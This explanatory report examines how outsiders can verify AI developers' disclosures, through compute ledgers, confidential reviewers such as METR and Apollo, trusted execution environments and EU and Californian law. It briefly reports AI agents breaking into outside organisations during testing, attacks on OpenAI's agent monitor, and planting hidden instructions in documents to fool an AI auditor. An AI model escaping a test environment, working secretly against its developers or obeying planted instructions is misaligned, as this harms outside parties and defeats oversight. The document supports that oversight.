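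Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check for a 90% chance of catching, within a month, a run at least twice as large as a set limit. If a company owns 100,000 H100s and each stores a hash about once every ten days, the inspectors need to check 771 chips a year for a limit of about 10^25 operations. For a limit about 13 times higher, they need to check only 60, because a larger run leaves hashes on more chips. For a limit of 10^22 operations, the size of the fine-tuning run in the ledger, the same formula gives about 764,000 checks a year, or more than seven per chip.

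Shavit also estimated that catching training runs on the scale of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 nuclear inspectors in 2021.

The plan has several practical problems. The chip's software has to know which part of the memory holds the weights, and different training programs put them in different places. It also has to distinguish AI training from other work. Until someone solves that, Shavit would let owners exempt some of their chips, and the inspectors' findings would not cover those. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Their number has grown quickly. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, according to an estimate cited by Baker and colleagues.

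Shavit's idea is still mostly a design. Later work by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud on proof-of-training-data supplied only part of the fourth step. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated logging weights on chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described such schemes as nascent.

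### How inspectors reconstructed South Africa's uranium

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They can check that a declaration is correct by measuring the declared material, but to check that it is complete, they have to work out how much material ought to exist.

South Africa agreed to inspections in September 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material the following month. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete. South Africa had been enriching uranium since the 1970s. Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb, by dividing uranium into a small enriched part and a large depleted part. The uranium-235 in the two parts must add up to the amount that went in, so inspectors can compare the totals to look for missing material.

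The totals didn't match at first. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) explains that the pilot plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium, had no formal system for measuring the depleted uranium because it was worth so little. The inspectors turned to other records, including the plant's electricity use since 1980, the periods when its equipment was working, and its registers of material going in and out. These agreed with each other and with the declared production. South Africa was required to keep records for only five years, but it still had many from as far back as the mid-1970s. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

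Six months later, South Africa's president announced that the country had once built nuclear weapons. South Africa had melted down the uranium from them and returned it to the state atomic energy company ten days before the inspection agreement took effect. The inspectors had counted that uranium in the inventory without knowing that the bombs had existed. In 1992 they had also visited an air force target range in the Kalahari desert and found no evidence of nuclear testing there, although South Africa had completed two shafts for nuclear tests at the site in the 1970s and then abandoned them. A compute ledger has the same weakness, since it can balance without showing what the chips were for.

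The announcement gave the inspectors access to weapons records and staff. By September 1993 they had made four more visits to examine the discrepancy and gone through thousands of operating records. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the discrepancy at the pilot plant had shrunk substantially, and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced. Some records, including those for the ordinary uranium in experimental devices, had never existed.

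An outside estimate left more room for doubt. Cochran (1993), in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, estimated that South Africa had about 731 kg of high-enriched uranium, enough for 12 Hiroshima-type bombs, plus a discrepancy in the accounts equal to two more bombs.

The IAEA still finds it harder to conclude that a country's declarations are complete than to verify the material declared. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 countries. In another 61 with the same inspection agreements, it could conclude this only about declared material, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A 2026 EU statement to the IAEA's board gave the figures as 75 and 63.

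### Where the comparison with uranium fails

The South African calculation worked because inspectors could weigh the remaining uranium and compare it with what went in. An hour of chip time leaves nothing to measure afterwards, whether the chip was training a secret model or waiting for a repair, so an auditor depends entirely on records made at the time. If Tarn's power readings and job logs no longer exist, nobody can reconstruct them by examining the chips, unless the chips kept logs of the kind Shavit proposed.

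Uranium also leaves traces. The inspectors in South Africa took samples inside and around buildings, and the IAEA (2025) reported that its checks had proved that nuclear material was once present at three undeclared sites in Iran. But a data centre that has trained a secret model looks the same afterwards as one that hasn't. Tarn could delete the job logs and move the finished weights to a few ordinary disks.

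A bomb also needs many kilograms of enriched uranium, which takes a large plant to produce. Tarn could download another developer's published model and fine-tune it in secret with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original. It could also copy weights.bin as often as it liked, whereas the material in the uranium accounts can't be duplicated. Each copy could become a new version with its own training and test results.

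## What can a reviewer with confidential access confirm?

Secret fine-tuning may leave no trace on Tarn's chips, but someone at Tarn would know about it and would probably have written something down. A confidential reviewer is an outside person or organization that a developer lets see withheld material under agreed terms, often with staff interviews. The reviewer compares what the developer published with what it withheld, and tells the public whether the published part is fair. Readers can't examine the evidence themselves, so they need to know how much of it the reviewer saw.

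Suppose Tarn publishes a safety report with four passages blacked out, and a reviewer who has read the full text calls the public version fair. Readers can conclude little from that verdict unless the reviewer also answers five questions.

1. What did the reviewer ask to see? Someone who asked only for the four passages has checked far less than someone who asked for every test record.
2. What did Tarn refuse to show? Readers should be more careful about any conclusion that depends on it, even if Tarn had a good reason.
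3. Who chose the material? Fifty transcripts that Tarn picked are much weaker evidence than fifty that the reviewer drew at random.
4. What did Tarn remove from the reviewer's own report, and why? The reviewer should also state which conclusions rest on the missing parts.
5. Who could edit the report or stop its publication? If Tarn could, the public might see only the favourable reviews, just as it might see only the best of ten test runs.

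Most experience with such reviews so far comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it reviews, though it accepts free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

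Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR has reviewed several of them. In the first, from 2025, Anthropic argued that its models had a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the redactions, so METR could comment on the redactions. Both organisations revised their texts during the review. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

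The next review covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic showed METR five passages it had redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic produced two versions of its report, dated 11 February and 3 March, so METR (2026) published a review of each and an appendix on the differences. Other reviewers should copy this simple precaution, because a developer could otherwise edit a report after the review and keep the endorsement.

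Evidence can also be missing from a report that has no redactions. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on the risk that AI would speed up AI research. Anthropic had not asked for comments on any specific redactions, but the section relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which it only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence during other work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

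METR (2026) nevertheless found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and METR had previously found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. A reviewer can therefore be useful even without much confidential evidence, by checking whether the published argument supports its conclusion.

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report shows what confidential access adds. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one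 of the main indicators. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's public sentence was technically compatible with the figure of 1.97, which is below 2, but most readers would have imagined a figure well below 2. Nobody could have discovered from the public report that the figure was so close to 2. METR only had to compare the public and confidential versions to see this.

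A reviewer can also keep its own report fairly free of redactions. In early 2026 METR examined the risk of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) causing harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, but they had no editorial control, according to METR posts collected in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states near the top that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". That statement answers most of the fourth question, and any reviewer who can truthfully make it should include it.

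### When most of the evidence is missing

METR could not write that sentence in November 2026, when it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. That labour costs much less than re-running part of a large training run, though Anthropic's staff also spent a good deal of time on the assessment.

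The table applies the five questions to this assessment, using Brinsa's account and the long extracts from METR's report that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did METR ask to see? | Test scores, including those of unreleased models; figures on training, computing and headcount; staff surveys; about 15 interviews. It did not ask to use the unreleased models |
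| What did Anthropic refuse? | A small number of items it considered too sensitive, and some interview topics |
| Who chose the material? | METR made the requests, but two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for it |
| What did Anthropic remove, and why? | Most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers |
| Who controlled the text? | METR controlled the methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public |

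METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Readers can follow part of the reasoning, because METR published an estimate, based on a combined score from many tests, that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Readers can also see that other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

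Readers can't follow the more worrying part of METR's review, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind it. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months, and warned that it could. METR also wrote that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Another reviewer with the same files might therefore have reached a different conclusion, and readers can't judge how likely that is.

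METR's report included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, according to a German version, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The table and other notes in the text account for every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, although METR had to describe some of them vaguely to keep the information confidential. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, which left the public relying on its judgement far more than was ideal.

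Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. This is a reasonable argument against publication, but a much weaker one against showing the full report to a second confidential reader, who could catch METR's mistakes without publishing anything.

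A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report, and Anthropic declined because public disclosure could help other developers. The committee's chair replied in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that commercial secrecy "does not preclude" confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

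### Six days at OpenAI

Time can limit a review as much as redactions can. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. According to Mother Jones, they at first had only two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. That gave the three of them at most 18 working days combined, compared with nearly 140 for the later assessment at Anthropic.

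The investigators had far more records than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their August report that these agents were less reliable than human researchers and had much worse judgement. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' summaries often left out key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

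AI readers are still better than leaving most of the records unread, provided the reviewer discloses how it used them and checks their work. Suppose AI agents sort a million records and mark nearly all of them harmless. A person could then read a random sample of 300 of the "harmless" records. If 1% of the records marked harmless were actually important, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one, by the same formula as for spot checks of training. Finding none would be fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But an error rate just below 1% would still mean that nearly 10,000 important records had been marked harmless, and the one that explains an accident could easily be among them.

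A reviewer can make better use of a short visit by asking a narrower question. By October, one METR employee and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and METR reports that they found several new weaknesses. They didn't have to read everything, because one successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists.

### Reviewers with desks and badges

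In autumn 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, offered to let reviewers stay longer, with much the same access as an employee. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings.

By mid-October, six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object to a redaction in public without revealing the redacted material. These terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

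Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for reviewers, with METR in the highest. Reviewers in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, work on narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A favourable review from the lowest tier is therefore weaker evidence than one from METR, because the public can't tell whether Anthropic has blocked an unfavourable one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio wider rights after its current review.

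Another difference is that METR takes no payment. Constantin reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm that is also supplying evaluators, at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic wrote that pooled or government funds, which don't exist yet, should pay for evaluators.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers have, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needed. The table summarises the terms, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes and discusses at length.

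| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run; a broader study of monitoring still under discussion |
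| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI; a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication as the work goes on |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and they are good on some of the five questions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions, and its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess.

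The terms are weaker on who chooses the material, because OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

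### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Several critics argued that these terms fell well short of what Altman had promised. thezvi pointed out that the projects are short, that the assessors can't read staff's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three former OpenAI safety researchers called the terms a retreat. One recalled outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more.

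Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI often approves individual members of a review team and has set different terms for each organisation. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Transluce said at the outset that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

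OpenAI defended the terms by saying that it had to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, that there were no agreed standards for such reviews yet, and that this was only a first phase. Those reasons may justify the terms, but the critics are right that they are not what Altman promised. The reviews can still be useful, since METR can learn a lot about one training run if it has the records of that run.

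The harder question is whether each reviewer has enough access to check the claims assigned to it. Apollo and OpenAI began arguing about this in public in early December, less than three weeks after the announcement. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had planned, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still under way.

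Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Chen added that assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He confirmed that it was a reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is one stage of training, so the two men seem to agree about most of the facts. They disagree about whether this access is a starting point or the whole assessment. Neither has named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

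It matters because Apollo has four claims to assess:

- training did not reward models for working against their developers;
- strong tests do not provoke such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them;
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Records of one reinforcement-learning run could support the first claim only for that run, and could help with the fourth. But they would contain no evidence about what models did when staff later used them for ordinary work, so Apollo could not assess the third claim. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

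In a post on 8 November, a week before the agreements, Apollo Research wrote that evaluators needed persistent, deep access to verify the four claims. A four-month pilot on one training stage would not meet that standard. If the talks fail, the most useful thing Apollo can publish is a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI would then have to explain specific refusals rather than dispute a general complaint.

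### An AI model as the confidential reader

Many of these arguments are about what a human reviewer might reveal after the review. One way to avoid this is to have an AI model read the files inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and release only the answers to agreed questions.

Tarn and an auditor would first write and sign a plan that specifies the files, the exact instructions for the model, any ordinary code, and the form of the answer. Tarn would then encrypt its files so that only the program inside the TEE could read them. The auditor would check the attestation to confirm that the TEE was running the agreed plan on the agreed model, much as both sides approved the software in Google's double-blind pilot. The model would need public weights so that both sides could examine it.

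The plan can strictly limit the output. For example, the auditor might ask once a week whether Tarn was training on a certain kind of personal data, and ordinary code could block any output except yes or no. A year of answers would come to 52 bits, less than it takes to store the word "textbooks". Tarn might well accept this for files it would never let a person read.

The model will sometimes raise a false alarm. Tarn could then appeal by correcting a misleading detail in the files or by proposing a second question whose answer would clear it up. If the model mistook a product's internal name for a politician's, for instance, a second question could establish what the name meant. The appeal would also run inside the TEE, so the auditor still wouldn't see the files.

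However, appeals correct only false alarms. If the model misses something that Tarn would rather hide, Tarn has no reason to complain, and the auditor won't know. The investigators at OpenAI could compare their AI agents' summaries with the original records, but an auditor who sees one bit a week can't. The plan could call for a deliberately oversensitive model, which would miss less but lead to more appeals from Tarn. Somebody would still have to test the model beforehand on files with known problems.

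Tarn could also try to fool the model, for instance by hiding an instruction to answer "no" in a document. It could practise on its own copy of the model until the trick worked. To make this harder, the plan could list several models and have the TEE pick one at random for each run. Each side could also add a secret filter for such tricks.

A working prototype runs example plans in a real TEE. In one, a person submits her chat messages and a company may ask only how many are about work and how many are personal. But the prototype is a demonstration in which anyone can log in as either side and see both sides' data, and nobody with a real interest in cheating has tried to break it. It also hasn't shown that a model can answer difficult questions about a large company's files. To work out what a cluster of chips was doing, for example, the model might need background knowledge that isn't in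 the files it receives.

Even a perfect AI reader would read only the files Tarn gave it, so Tarn could supply the records of one training run and leave out another. A human auditor with much wider access would still have to visit from time to time to check that the files came from the systems Tarn uses and to look for new questions. The AI reader could do some of the checking in the months between visits.

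### Material that nobody mentions

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found Anthropic's August report moderately reassuring, on the assumption that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. A confidential reviewer can test part of that assumption. A reviewer who reads the four passages that Tarn blacked out can confirm that they contain trade secrets, as Tarn claims, and not a failed test. But Tarn's second round of tests, the one on the company laptop, was never in the report, so there is no redaction to ask about. A reviewer who asks for all the test results will receive whatever Tarn decides to call all of them.

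Reviewers have a better chance of finding missing material if they can search for it themselves instead of requesting it. METR's staff inside Anthropic might find a folder they wouldn't have known to ask for. They are less likely to find a laptop that isn't connected to the company's systems, so they also need to talk to employees. According to CNA, METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. An employee may tell a reviewer something in private that they wouldn't say in front of a manager.

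The reviewer may still be unable to publish what an employee tells it. Under Apollo's terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If Tarn used the same terms and an employee mentioned the laptop, Tarn could refuse to confirm the story, and the reviewer could disclose the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. If no employee mentioned the laptop, the reviewer would publish the same report it would have published had those tests never taken place.

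## What does the law require, and what happens if a disclosure is incomplete?

A reviewer working under an agreement with Tarn can ask about the laptop, but Tarn can refuse to answer, and the only consequence may be that the reviewer's report mentions the refusal. Regulators and courts, however, can demand particular records, penalise a company that leaves some out and, in some cases, send people to inspect. But each law covers different material, and most of these powers work only if somebody knows what to ask for.

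### The file a developer must keep

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep an up-to-date file on how it trained and tested the model, including the test results. The developer must give this file on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary.

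An annex lists what the file must contain. DATUREX's *Annex XI* includes the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of weights and licence. Prighter's *Annex XI* adds the number of operations used in training, the training time and the energy consumption. These figures are useful for a compute ledger. If Tarn's file gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 68 days, the AI Office could ask how many chips Tarn had and what they were used for during the other 22 days.

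Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, must also describe how they evaluated the model and give the results. Where applicable, they must describe how they tried to provoke bad behaviour and how they fine-tuned the model. The item on evaluations lists criteria, metrics and methods, but not the number of runs, so Tarn could describe only its best run and argue that it had completed the item.

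The Act exempts developers from keeping the file for a model without systemic risk if they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information about its architecture and use. They don't have to publish the training code or data to qualify. The authorities may therefore have less documentation for such a model than for a closed one, though the developer must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

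### From a letter to the source code

The Commission usually starts with a written request under Article 91, which lets it ask for the file and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is following the Act. The request must state its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains fully responsible for anything they leave out.

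Whether a disclosure is complete depends on the wording of the request. If the Commission asks Tarn for every dataset it used to train the model in weights.bin, an answer without the textbooks is incomplete and Tarn risks a fine. But Tarn could leave out the tests on the laptop, because the Commission asked only about data. A request for the results of every test on any version of the model, published or not, would cover them.

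If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and it can also do so to investigate systemic risks. *Article 92* allows it to request access to the model, including the source code, and to appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, explains what that access can include:

- the source code and the weights;
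- the machines that host the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The developer may not impose limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. This makes it harder for the developer to collect the test questions and prepare the model for them.

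With this access, an evaluator could determine in an afternoon whether weights.bin matches the deployed model by hashing the weights on the live servers and comparing the result with the file's hash. It is less certain that the evaluator could check how the weights were derived, because the regulation's examples don't mention training data or earlier checkpoints. Employee-level access might well include both, but a developer could argue that a dataset isn't part of the model.

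When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must also consider under the regulation any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it could count against some of the most experienced candidates. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and its three other assessors would presumably be relevant.

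Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office also supervises AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, and can inspect premises and interview people when investigating them. Tarn's chatbot is such a system. Of all the Commission's powers, these seem the most likely to uncover the laptop, if officials have a reason to investigate the chatbot.

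Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include failing to answer a request, supplying incomplete information and refusing access for an evaluation, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years to impose a fine. Each formal step it takes, such as another request, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it later learns that it relied on incomplete or misleading information.

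### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, a few weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training-data summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

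The AI Accountability Lab listed only 20 models that lacked a summary that month. Either the Commission knew of developers that the researchers hadn't found, or it used a stricter standard for what counts as a summary.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer. According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system. But requests to model developers under Article 91 are binding whatever their title, and ignoring one can lead to a fine.

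These requests can make companies publish a summary, but WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* states that the Commission will not audit the content of the summaries, though it can act on complaints or on alerts from its scientific panel. An omission like Tarn's textbooks would therefore probably go unnoticed unless somebody complained. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, which may matter more than its own checks. Models already on the market before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

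The next requests concerned the summer's accidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during testing. The AI Office wrote to both companies after it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. This is the clearest case so far of a regulator using the Act to seek information missing from a partial disclosure.

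On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission doesn't seem to have announced a fine for an incomplete answer.

The two companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts some research. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Four members of the European Parliament argue that the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the rules from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses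 control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* reports both positions.

If the four members are right, Tarn could refuse to hand over records of a stronger model that it had built but never released, whereas if Regnier is right, it could refuse only until something went wrong. Under either reading, the Commission could not routinely demand a full list of a developer's unreleased models.

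The AI Office also has only about 125 staff for all its work. Regnier said the Act had already forced companies to give regulators information, but he declined to give details, so the public can't judge how complete that information was.

### Platforms and their ranking code

The EU's Digital Services Act covers recommender systems, such as X's For You feed, on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bekavac and Mayer describe three ways to get information about these systems. Platforms must tell the public the systems' main parameters in plain language. Regulators can demand an explanation of a system's design and logic. Vetted researchers can obtain non-public data they need to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health.

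It is unclear whether the researchers' right extends to source code. Bekavac and Mayer point out that nothing in the provision excludes code, but the Act doesn't name it either. Platforms usually comply by providing documents, audit reports and negotiated access. X published its code voluntarily, so its releases don't show what a researcher could demand under the Act.

A plain-language list of parameters can also satisfy the law and still leave an auditor with Class II components, where the logic is visible but the values are not. Bekavac and Mayer suggest requesting matched scores for posts with and without a blue checkmark. These would probably be easier to get than the ranking code, because the Act clearly gives researchers a right to data.

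The Commission can fine a platform up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for giving it incomplete information, and up to 6% for breaking the Act's main duties.

### Redactions and whistleblowers in California

California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Tarn's declared run used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so this duty wouldn't apply to Tarn even if all the unexplained computing in its ledger had gone into the same model.

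*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, allows only "necessary" redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets or public safety, and requires the developer to describe and justify each one. A reader could learn what is missing and why from a note such as "Two test questions about pathogens, which could help an attacker", but would have grounds to complain if the note were only "Removed for security".

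The five-year duty to keep the full text doesn't require the developer to show it to anyone, so the duty is useful mainly if the state's Attorney General or a court later demands the text. It also doesn't cover tests that never appeared in a document, such as Tarn's second round.

A separate rule covers some of these omissions. According to Counsel Stack, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could break this rule by reporting a good result on a test for dangerous abilities and hiding a much worse one, but not by hiding bad results on ordinary questions.

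The maximum penalty is $1 million, according to BillTrack50. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, compared with 3% under the AI Act. The largest developers could pay it easily, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent.

The state would usually need an insider to tell it that a document was misleading. California's *SB 53* bars developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who ran the model's safety tests might qualify, but an accountant who noticed an invoice that contradicted the disclosure would have to rely on other employment laws.

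From 2027, the Attorney General will publish an annual anonymised report on whistleblowers' disclosures, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or an employee's identity (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*), so readers may learn that employees reported problems but not which company's documents were incomplete.

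### What a court can make a company hand over

In a lawsuit, a company can't limit its answers to the scope it has declared. Suppose a publisher sues Tarn in a US federal court for copying its textbooks. During discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other, the publisher asks for records of every text that Tarn used in training. As long as the cost is proportionate to the case, Tarn has to search its invoices, messages and computers for anything relevant, rather than just point to corpus.txt. Several rules make it risky to leave something out.

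1. Once Tarn expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting records that may be relevant.
2. Tarn's lawyer has to sign its answers. The signature certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry first, and the court can penalise the lawyer as well as Tarn if that is untrue.
3. If Tarn withholds a document because it contains confidential legal advice, it must list the document and describe it well enough for the publisher to challenge the claim. If it withholds material on other grounds, it must say so.
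4. Trade secrets usually get protection instead of an exemption. The judge can let named experts read train.py on a computer with no internet connection, in a supervised room, with limits on what they copy.
5. The publisher's lawyers can question Tarn's engineers under oath.

A partial disclosure normally lacks a log of withheld documents. Outsiders reading Tarn's published report can't tell how many documents Tarn left out, but the publisher gets that log and can ask the judge to examine a doubtful entry in private.

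If Tarn breaks the rules, the judge can treat a disputed fact as proved, make Tarn pay the publisher's costs or, in extreme cases, decide the whole lawsuit against it. If Tarn deliberately destroyed electronic records to keep them from the publisher, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to Tarn, which removes much of the benefit of destroying them.

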